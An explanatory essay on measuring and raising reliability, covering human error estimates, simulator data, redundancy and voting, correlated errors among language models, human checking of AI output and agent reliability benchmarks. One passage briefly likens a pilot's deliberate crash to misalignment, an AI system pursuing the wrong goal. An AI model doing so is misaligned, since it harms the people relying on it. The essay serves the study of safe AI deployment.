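Bell and Holroyd give an example in which an operator has to return a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The nominal error probability for this type of task is 0.003. The operator is fairly inexperienced, has to use a technique opposite to the familiar one, and underestimates the danger.

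| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, or about 0.11. The three conditions raise the task's estimated failure rate from 0.3% to about 11%.

Suppose a second analyst picks the same task type and conditions but judges each condition to be half as serious. The proportions become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the multipliers 1.4, 3.5 and 2.2, and the estimate drops to 0.032. The method cannot detect a mistake in either analyst's work.

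The nominal probability is uncertain too. HEART gives it a range of 0.0008 to 0.009, and applying the three multipliers to both ends gives 0.03 to 0.33. The review's range of 0.07 to 0.58 does not follow from these three conditions. Because the multiplication is only a convenient rule, the product can exceed 1 when there are enough bad conditions, and the analyst then has to replace it with 1.

### How much of this is judgment

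Some evidence supports these methods. In a 1997 study that Bell and Holroyd describe, 30 practitioners each estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a quick screening method for nuclear plants. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and no method was clearly better than the others. But the study also found room for improvement in how consistently practitioners used all three.

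A correlation shows that analysts can tell error-prone tasks from safer ones, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is right. Swain and Guttmann claimed little more for their handbook. They thought its probabilities should be good enough for judging the relative merits of different designs and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

HEART's multipliers are based on little data. To update them, Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and other sources, but only 180 papers met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error counts. They derived each multiplier by looking at how the results clustered and estimating the worst case, using expert judgment to deal with outliers. The original multiplier for having more team members than a task needs came from two studies. The update added a third, in which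 learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when an extra person was in the car.

Bell and Williams concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions were still fit for purpose, including some for which they found no new evidence either way. The multipliers for the other six went up, with the one for inconsistent displays and procedures rising from 1.2 to 3. Williams invented HEART and his company helped pay for the review, so an independent check would be welcome.

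In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, NRC staff members Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty human reliability analysis methods worldwide and write that many of the older ones lacked a strong basis in data. They add that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. A twofold difference between a measured AI failure rate and a HEART or THERP estimate is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in reliability.

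### Error rates in simulators

Nuclear operators regularly practice emergencies in full-scale copies of their control rooms, which lets researchers count errors instead of estimating them. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute does this in a project called HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction). Between 2017 and 2019, it collected 165 training records from simulators of a digital control room. The crews faced 20 kinds of trouble, including earthquakes, power cuts and leaks of cooling water. Experts reviewed recordings and computer logs, divided the crews' work into small tasks, and marked each task a success or a failure. A departure from the procedure counted as an error only if it could directly or indirectly harm the plant's safety.

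Park and colleagues list the results for 22 types of task. The groups below add up their counts.

| Kind of task | Occasions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 22,792 | 27 | 0.12% |
| Interpreting the situation | 213 | 1 | 0.47% |
| Planning and giving instructions | 5,186 | 84 | 1.6% |
| Operating equipment and notifying others | 3,771 | 77 | 2.0% |
| All | 31,962 | 189 | 0.59% |

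The planning figures come from older, analog control rooms, so the total mixes two kinds of workplace.

The crews succeeded on 99.4 percent of tasks overall, but their reliability varied widely by task. About 71 percent of the tasks were gathering information, which people do very reliably. Operators who had to compare a reading with a limit made 1 error in 6,930 attempts. Supervisors who had to tell an operator to adjust equipment made 53 errors in 830 attempts, or 6.4 percent, a rate more than 400 times as high. The 99.4 percent average therefore applies to little beyond this mix of tasks.

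The figures are also uncertain when errors are rare or a task was seldom observed. Crews looking for abnormal conditions made no errors in 1,594 attempts, and Park and colleagues put the 95th percentile of their estimate of the true error rate at about 1 in 830. Crews also made no errors in diagnosing what had gone wrong with the plant, but they made only 12 diagnoses, so the same calculation gives a 95th percentile of 14.5 percent. The simulators have produced very little evidence about diagnosis, even though it is closer than gauge reading to the work people want to give AI systems.

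In the United States, the NRC collects simulator results in a database called SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application). Plant staff enter results for each training objective, which can be one step of a procedure or several. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) lists 14 objectives for a scenario in which a steam generator tube bursts and a valve sticks open. They include reporting the alarms, identifying the damaged generator, isolating it, and cooling the reactor. If each objective had a 1 percent chance of failure and all 14 were essential, the crew would fail about 13 percent of the time. An error rate per objective therefore cannot be compared directly with HuREX's error rate per small task.

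The data also have to match the situation the analyst is studying. The SACADA database records conditions such as workload and whether the crew is following a procedure or working from its own knowledge. Depending on the kind of mental work, these conditions can combine in 60,000 to 3 million ways, far too many to collect enough examples of each, so analysts pool situations that seem similar. Some use a statistical test to decide which situations to pool. Others use expert judgment, which then affects the result even when every error in the database was observed.

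IDHEAS-DATA, the collection by Xing and colleagues, covers a wider range of work. It combines simulator results, operating records from nuclear plants and other industries, laboratory experiments and expert opinion. Twenty of its 27 tables cover separate influences on human performance, including noise, fatigue, staffing and interruptions, and another gathers evidence on the lowest error rates people achieve. It therefore provides figures for particular conditions rather than one human error rate that an AI system could be asked to match.

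The 2 percent error rate for operating equipment in HuREX is close to the rate of wrong drug doses in hospitals that Ord and colleagues cite, but neither figure measures how many of the errors caused harm. Simulators also differ from real operation in how they affect a crew. A crew in a training session expects something to go wrong, so it may be more alert than a crew in the middle of an uneventful night, but it is also spared the fear that a real accident would cause.

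### What checking changes

People often notice their own mistakes, and their colleagues notice others. Measured human reliability depends on how often this happens, because an error that someone corrects in time may not count as a failure.

| Who was working | Errors | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone, simpler simulator | 68 | 6 | 9% |
| Students alone, more complicated simulator | 82 | 0 | 0% |
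| Operators alone, simpler simulator | 52 | 12 | 23% |
| Operators alone, more complicated simulator | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Crews, full analog control room | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| Crews, full digital control room | 251 | 65 | 26% |

These totals come from the counts in Park and colleagues. Crews left about 70 percent of their errors uncorrected, even though they could check their own work and each other's. Correcting a quarter of all errors would raise a success rate of 99.4 percent to just under 99.6 percent. The crews would have had to correct 90 percent of their errors to gain a whole nine, which means cutting the error rate tenfold.

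Some existing methods assume that checking works far better. One multiplies the error probability by 0.1 if people review their own work and by 0.5 if there is an extra crew member, so with both, only 5 percent of errors would go uncorrected. Park and colleagues think that multiplying the factors may be reasonable but that their values may need to change.

How much the colleagues contributed is less clear. Comparing the crews with the lone operators suggests that colleagues help, but the two groups also differed in their simulators and tasks. Of the tasks that both groups did, neither group did better on every one. Crews misjudged the state of an indicator 0.20 percent of the time, compared with 0.56 percent for operators working alone on the more complicated simulator. On simple switching operations, the crews' error rate was 1.3 percent and the lone operators' was 0.8 percent. A proper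 test would give the same tasks on the same simulator to people with and without a colleague.

How often crews correct their errors also depends on the kind of error. In the digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information but only 10 of 77 in operating equipment or notifying others. In the analog rooms, they corrected 9 of 20 errors in operating equipment or notifying others. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared screens make it easier to notice a misread value, while having to find the right page on a personal workstation creates extra work and more chances for error. With so few cases, the difference between the two kinds of room is only weak evidence.

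The experiment with lone participants also recorded when people corrected their own mistakes. Some noticed within seconds and went back to the procedure or the display. Others did not notice, and corrected the mistake only because a later step in the procedure required them to repeat the task or check something related. All three corrections by operators on the more complicated simulator happened this second way. Much of what looks like human vigilance may therefore result from how the procedure was written.

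### Ten nines behind the wheel

An error rate of 1 in 169, as in HuREX, makes people look unreliable, but Vance reached nearly the opposite conclusion from American traffic statistics. There is about one death per 100 million miles of driving. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one death per 10 billion decisions, so drivers are right 99.99999999 percent of the time. (The essay prints one 9 too many.) Vance compared this with the best models for recognizing handwritten digits, which were then right about 99.9 percent of the time, and with a text-generation system from Redwood Research that reached about 99.997 percent.

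She applied the same method to flying and cosmetic surgery. About 40 million commercial flights a year led to only a handful of fatal crashes, so if each flight gives a pilot 100 chances to crash, pilots fail about once in a billion chances. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients. If each operation gives a surgeon 200 chances to kill the patient, surgeons make a fatal mistake about once in 60 million chances.

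Vance called these estimates rough and was confident that any version of the arithmetic would put people many orders of magnitude ahead. But the number of decisions is a guess, and each tenfold change in it changes the estimated reliability by one nine, even if people drive the same way. Deaths per mile can also be restated in units that don't require guessing the number of decisions. The table does this for deaths and, for comparison, for police-reported crashes, assuming one every 500,000 miles, roughly the American rate.

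| Unit | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, at 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| One mile | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| One ten-mile trip | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| One hour at 30 miles an hour | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 17,000 |
| One year of 12,000 miles | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 42 |
| Fifty such years | 1 in 170 | about 1.2 crashes |

The same driving can look extremely reliable or careless, depending on how it is measured. Drivers' reliability can be quoted as ten nines per decision, even though the average driver will be in a reported crash at some point.

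### What the ten nines measure

Several readers of Vance's essay objected that she had counted the wrong thing. One wrote that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because another decision can easily correct most of the bad ones. Drivers who drift out of their lane steer back, and those who get too close to the car in front slow down. One reader recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have the time and ability to correct it. This is weak evidence, but it fits the simulator results better than a rate of one error in a billion does.

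Suppose a driver makes one poor decision every ten miles. At 100 decisions per mile, that is an error rate of 1 in 1,000, or three nines. The other seven nines in Vance's figure must then come from whatever stops a poor decision from killing someone: the driver's own corrections, other drivers getting out of the way, good brakes, wide lanes, seat belts and luck. Vance's comparison with digit recognition is therefore unfair, because she counted every misread digit as a failure but counted a driver's mistake only if somebody died.

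Readers also gave some of the credit to engineers, who over the past century have designed roads and cars to make crashes less likely and less deadly. According to one comment, cars have steering wheels instead of joysticks because drivers using joysticks steered more precisely in tests but crashed more, since they could easily make an extreme movement by accident. Another reader pointed out that surgery used to be much deadlier, and that its safety today depends on tools, training and procedures that took many years to develop, rather than on surgeons being inherently more reliable than those in the past.

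A selection effect also biases tests of human ability that look at how rarely people cause disasters in jobs they already do. People are reliable at driving partly because they build roads that drivers can manage. If people could not steer within a lane at 70 miles an hour, the speed limit would be lower or the lanes would be wider. People might look hopeless at a job designed around a machine's strengths, as they would at any job that required a million multiplications a day.

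By the definition of reliability used here, a pilot who deliberately crashes a plane has failed, because the airline requires the pilot to land safely. One reader asked whether such crashes should count as human unreliability, since the passengers die either way. The person who replied compared them to misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues the wrong goal, rather than to error. Including them would barely change the reliability figure for pilots, since that person counted only eight on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them doubtful.

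The objections show that ten nines is a poor description of human judgment, but they do not make the standard any easier to meet. Passengers care about whether they arrive, regardless of who or what deserves the credit, so a replacement has to match the combined reliability of people and the systems that support them. Responding to the point about surgery, one reader argued that if people are reliable only because of training and procedures that an AI system cannot use, they are still more reliable than the AI system and probably should not be replaced by it.

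A self-driving car benefits from crash barriers, airbags and wide lanes as much as a human driver does. But it does not automatically slow down when it sees something it doesn't understand, which is how people avoid many accidents, and other road users may be worse at anticipating its mistakes than a person's. On the other hand, it never drinks or falls asleep. Nobody can calculate the net effect from error rates per decision, so the car should be compared with human drivers by deaths and injuries per mile on the same roads.

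## Getting high reliability from parts that fail

Good brakes and wide lanes keep most drivers' mistakes from killing anyone. Engineers can also give several parts of a system the same job, so that the system still works when one of them fails. Such a system can be far more reliable than any of its parts if the parts rarely fail together.

### A vote among three

Suppose three components do the same calculation, and the system uses whatever answer at least two of them give. Each component fails with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two components fail, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each, or if all three fail, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

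P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 percent, the vote fails about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for a single component. If p is above 50 percent, the vote fails more often than a single component. The formula also counts two wrong answers as a failed vote even if they differ from each other. In that case no answer has a majority, and the system could abstain.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens when the part that counts the votes can fail too. (These lectures appeared in print in 1956.) Let η be the probability that each input to the vote is wrong, and ε the probability that the counter reverses the result. The output is then wrong with probability

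ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

In a long calculation, results pass through many votes in a row. If each vote counter's failure probability, ε, is below 1/6 and the inputs start out right more than half the time, the error probability settles a little above ε, however many votes there are. With counters that fail 8 percent of the time, it settles at about 10 percent. If ε is 1/6 or more, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

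A network like this can't be more reliable than its last component. To remove that limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. After each operation, extra components switch most of the wires that disagree with the majority to match it. If each component fails once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives an unusable or wrong result about 3 percent of the time. With 5,000 wires, the failure rate is about 6 in a million, and with 10,000 it is about 3 in 10 billion. Adding wires can make this rate arbitrarily small, as long as each component fails less than about 1.07 percent of the time.

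Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this much redundancy impractical for the technology of his day, though not for components as small as nerve cells.

His result also depends on the errors being independent. Wires that branch off from the same source carry the same error, so his design shuffles each bundle to keep them from feeding into the same vote. He admitted that it was unrealistic to give every component a constant probability of failure, since the probability may depend on the inputs, the surroundings and earlier events.

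### When the parts fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts together for one shared reason, such as a power cut or a mistake in the specification that all of them follow. Suppose a tenth of each component's failures are of this kind and affect all three components at once. Each component still fails about 1 percent of the time, but 0.1 percentage points of that are shared and 0.9 are its own. The probability that the vote fails is now

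0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

That is about 12 in 10,000, four times the earlier figure, and 10 of the 12 come from the shared cause. Adding more voters barely helps:

| Number of voters | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 810 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

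Halving the components' independent failures would reduce the three-way vote's failures only from 12 to about 11 in 10,000, while halving the shared failures would reduce them to about 7. Once a system has some redundancy, finding the shared causes of failure usually helps more than improving or adding parts.

### Programs that different people wrote

Three copies of one program all contain the same bugs, so a majority vote can't catch them. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes.

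Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that hope. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

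Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, that would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Based on the published counts, an average program failed on about 702 tests in a million. At least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about 1 if their failures had been independent. A majority vote among the three would therefore have failed about one-nineteenth as often as an average program, which is a large improvement but far smaller than independent failures would have given.

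Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson report that about half the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble.

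The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters criticized the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about it.

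Two programs can also be useful without a vote. The Airbus A310 used a pair to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if the programs' results stayed too far apart. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems abstain when their programs disagree, which is reasonable when there is a safe way to stop. They don't protect against a mistake that both programs make.

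Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Whether this gives more reliable software depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

### Language models that make the same mistake

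*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both get it wrong. Among 71 models from one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models from another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

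Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also choose them more often. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a greater concern for anyone who wants to combine the best models, because those models may be less useful as checks on one another.

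This also affects systems in which one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, a judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

Majority voting is less reliable when the voters make the same errors. In the legal benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 voters made independent errors and were each right only 75 percent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time.

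The same study reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infers that the group "knows" the answers. That inference is weak, because if every question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their predictions reduces the variance of the error by about 53 percent when the correlation is 0.2, but by only 15 percent when it is 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen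 makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Some pairs of models share far more errors than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran models five times on each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and scored pairs by how often both gave the same wrong answer. The four pairs it uses as examples scored from 0.465 down to 0.021. A developer who wants two models to check each other should measure their shared errors on the actual task, because coming from different companies is poor evidence that models fail independently. Several agents running on one model are an especially poor choice for this. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates gave a misleading result.

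### A million steps without an error

Copies of one model can still correct each other if their mistakes are random slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

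Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model then stated its move and the resulting position, and both went into the next call.

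For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is wrong with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the probability that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 per move, so without voting it had practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would reduce the error rate to about one in a million, giving the whole run a 35 percent chance of success. A lead of three would reduce it to about one in a billion, and the run would succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. The actual run had no errors.

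Voting on every move was essential. If the system had compared complete solutions, hardly any would have been correct, and no two would have matched.

The vote also needed errors to be nearly independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random positions, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is encouraging, but at 1 error in 1,000, each run had only about ten errors, so up to about a quarter of errors could still recur. To reduce shared errors, the system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on noticeably more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

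One move took 18 votes even with the filters. In the two wrong answers shown in the published examples, the model had misread which disk was on top of a peg. Both answers proposed the same illegal move, but they wrote down the new position differently, so the system counted them as separate answers and the votes for that move were split.

### Why most work is not like the puzzle

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. It has a known strategy, so the model did not have to make a plan. Every step has exactly one right answer, and a computer can tell whether two answers match. The model needs no history beyond the current position and the previous move. Nothing irreversible happens during voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks.

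They distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and their main experiment tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, they also had the models decide how to split up a multiplication problem, though such a problem still has only one correct answer. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

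Preparing an invoice from a contract is less suitable. A clerk has to decide which clause applies, whether the customer qualifies for a discount and whether an unclear email changed the order. Two good descriptions of the same work may be worded differently, so somebody has to decide whether they count as the same vote. If the model misreads a discount clause 60 percent of the time, taking repeated votes makes the wrong reading more likely to be chosen. With one competing wrong answer and a required lead of three votes, the right reading would win only about 23 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single answer.

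One such step is enough to make a long task fail. Voting can correct a million random slips but leave a single misunderstanding in place, or make it more certain to affect the result. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between votes or using different models, which might help when an error depends on the exact wording. They also say it is not yet known which important problems people can split into small enough steps.

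### A person checking an AI system

Adding a person seems like a good way to avoid shared errors, since people and language models work so differently. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, responding to a test of how well AI models recognize laboratory hazards. The test's designers had judged models unsafe for identifying no more than 70 percent of the hazards. Radpour replies that a model can be useful below that level if a person is also looking for hazards.

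Suppose the person notices 80 percent of hazards and the AI system notices 60 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss a hazard with probability

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

Together they catch 92 percent, more than either does alone. By the same rule, a tired person who notices only half the hazards and a system that notices 70 percent would together catch 85 percent. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, so such gains are possible in practice.

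But the calculation assumes that the person is just as good at spotting the hazards that the AI misses as at spotting any others. Those hazards may be harder for everyone. The person may also look less carefully because an AI system has already looked, which is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

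The table applies this to the system that catches 60 percent of hazards, assuming that the person acts on every hazard it correctly reports.

| Share of the AI's misses that the person catches | Both miss | Caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 92% |
| 65% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 28% | 72% |

At 50 percent, the AI system adds nothing, because the person would have caught 80 percent without it. Below that, the pair does worse than the person alone. With a better AI system that catches 95 percent of hazards, the pair will catch at least that many even if the person stops looking. But if the person does stop, a manager who multiplied the miss rates would wrongly expect 99 percent and would be paying for checks that the person no longer does.

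Radpour calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case. He still argues that the errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises, but he gives no measurements of that correlation.

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects evidence that people often defer to automated advice. In one experiment, junior doctors read heart traces correctly 57 percent of the time on their own and 48 percent with a system that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Across several studies of medical decision support, doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing automated advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. The product rule leaves out such errors because it assumes that the AI can only add to what the person catches.

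The size of the harm depends on how often the advice is bad. In a randomized study of American clinicians, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If the overall effect were a weighted average of the two, the advice would raise accuracy as long as it was biased in less than about 20 to 28 percent of cases. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no statistically significant difference, so showing the AI system's reasons to the person checking it may not protect much against bad advice.

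Experts are less prone to automation bias than beginners but not immune. In a flight simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated warning, although they had earlier said they wouldn't. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to report. Each member probably assumed somebody else had checked.

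Stein worries most about systems that are nearly always right, because their users, like the clerks who check invoices, may learn that checking is a waste of time. People also lose skills they stop using, so a clerk may gradually get worse at spotting errors even when trying to.

Evidence supports some countermeasures. Aviation training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them about failures. People who feel personally accountable for the result also miss fewer problems and follow bad advice less often. Stein also recommends independent verification and regular reviews without the AI system. For example, a company could have the clerk work out the amount on some invoices before seeing the system's answer, and plant known errors to measure how many the clerk catches.

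### Reliable organizations with fallible members

Organizations can reach lower error rates than any of their members could alone. Suppose a clerk makes a mistake on 1 invoice in 100, and two colleagues check the work in turn. If each colleague catches 90 percent of the mistakes that reach them, only 1 invoice in 10,000 goes out with a mistake.

If each check catches 30 percent of the errors, which is close to what the nuclear crews managed in simulators, two checks leave about 1 invoice in 200 wrong. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 13 such checks, and 13 people would probably do worse than that if each expected someone else to find the mistake. An organization therefore gains more from checks that work in different ways than from repeating the same check. The bank's software can reject an account number whose check digits don't match. A customer who knows what they ordered may notice a wrong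 quantity that every clerk overlooked.

A hospital or an airline may therefore be 99.99 percent reliable even though no one who works there is. An AI system that replaces the whole process has to match that figure. But an AI model that is only 99 percent reliable can, like a clerk, still be part of a near-perfect service if the other parts catch nearly all of its mistakes.

If a company replaces the clerk and both colleagues, one by one, with copies of the same model, the procedure still has two checks, but they may fail because all three copies may misread the same clause. People with the same training share mistakes too, as the 27 programmers did. The company can measure how well its checks work by recording which errors each one catches, including those an earlier check missed.

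## Measuring how reliable an AI system is

A company learns how well its whole process works by recording which errors each check catches. To choose between two AI models or decide whether to install a new version, it also has to measure how often the model itself fails. Developers usually do this with a benchmark, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that the published score typically comes from a single run of each task.

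### Why one run per task is not enough

A model's output can vary between runs even when developers switch off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, because of rounding differences and changes in server load. A single run therefore can't show whether an agent fails only on certain tasks or could fail on any of them.

Repeated runs help to separate these cases, and researchers summarize them in two ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the share on which all k runs succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

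pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its runs at a task has a 99.999999 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs (pass@8, or 1 − 0.1^8), but about a 43 percent chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8, or 0.9^8).

The results change if some tasks always fail. In the table, the average success rate is 90 percent in every row.

| Tasks that always fail | Success rate on the others | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
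|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| 5 in 100 | 94.7% | 95% | 62% |
| 10 in 100 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

If an agent's average success rate is 90 percent, its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at a task, can be anywhere from 43 to 90 percent. It is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails the rest.

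Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, usually runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had instead had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks.

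Pass@k is a fair measure of usefulness only if somebody can pick out the successful run, as a programmer with good tests often can. It is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because the customer gets the result of the first run, and by then the money has left the account. Pass^k is closer to what the company running the agent needs to know.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They released the paper in February 2026 and published the final version later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference.

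| Dimension | What it covers | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Agreement in outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether small disturbances cause failures | Success rate with the disturbance, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
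| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with violations times their average severity |

The score for consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Two further metrics compare the types of action the agent took and the order in which it took them. Another measures how much its costs varied.

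To test robustness, the researchers made some of the agent's tools fail, changed the names and formats of data, and had GPT-4o reword the instructions in five ways. The score for each disturbance is the agent's success rate with the disturbance divided by its success rate without it, capped at 1. For example, an agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 percent when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75.

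To measure predictability, researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They then squared the gap between that confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. For an agent that states 90 percent confidence, the squared gap is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. They also calculated discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination is 0.5 if the ratings are no better than guesses.

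GPT-4o also checked records of the agents' actions for safety violations, such as wrong refunds or failure to verify a customer's identity. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging could hide a rare but disastrous violation.

### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require an agent to browse the web, use files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds.

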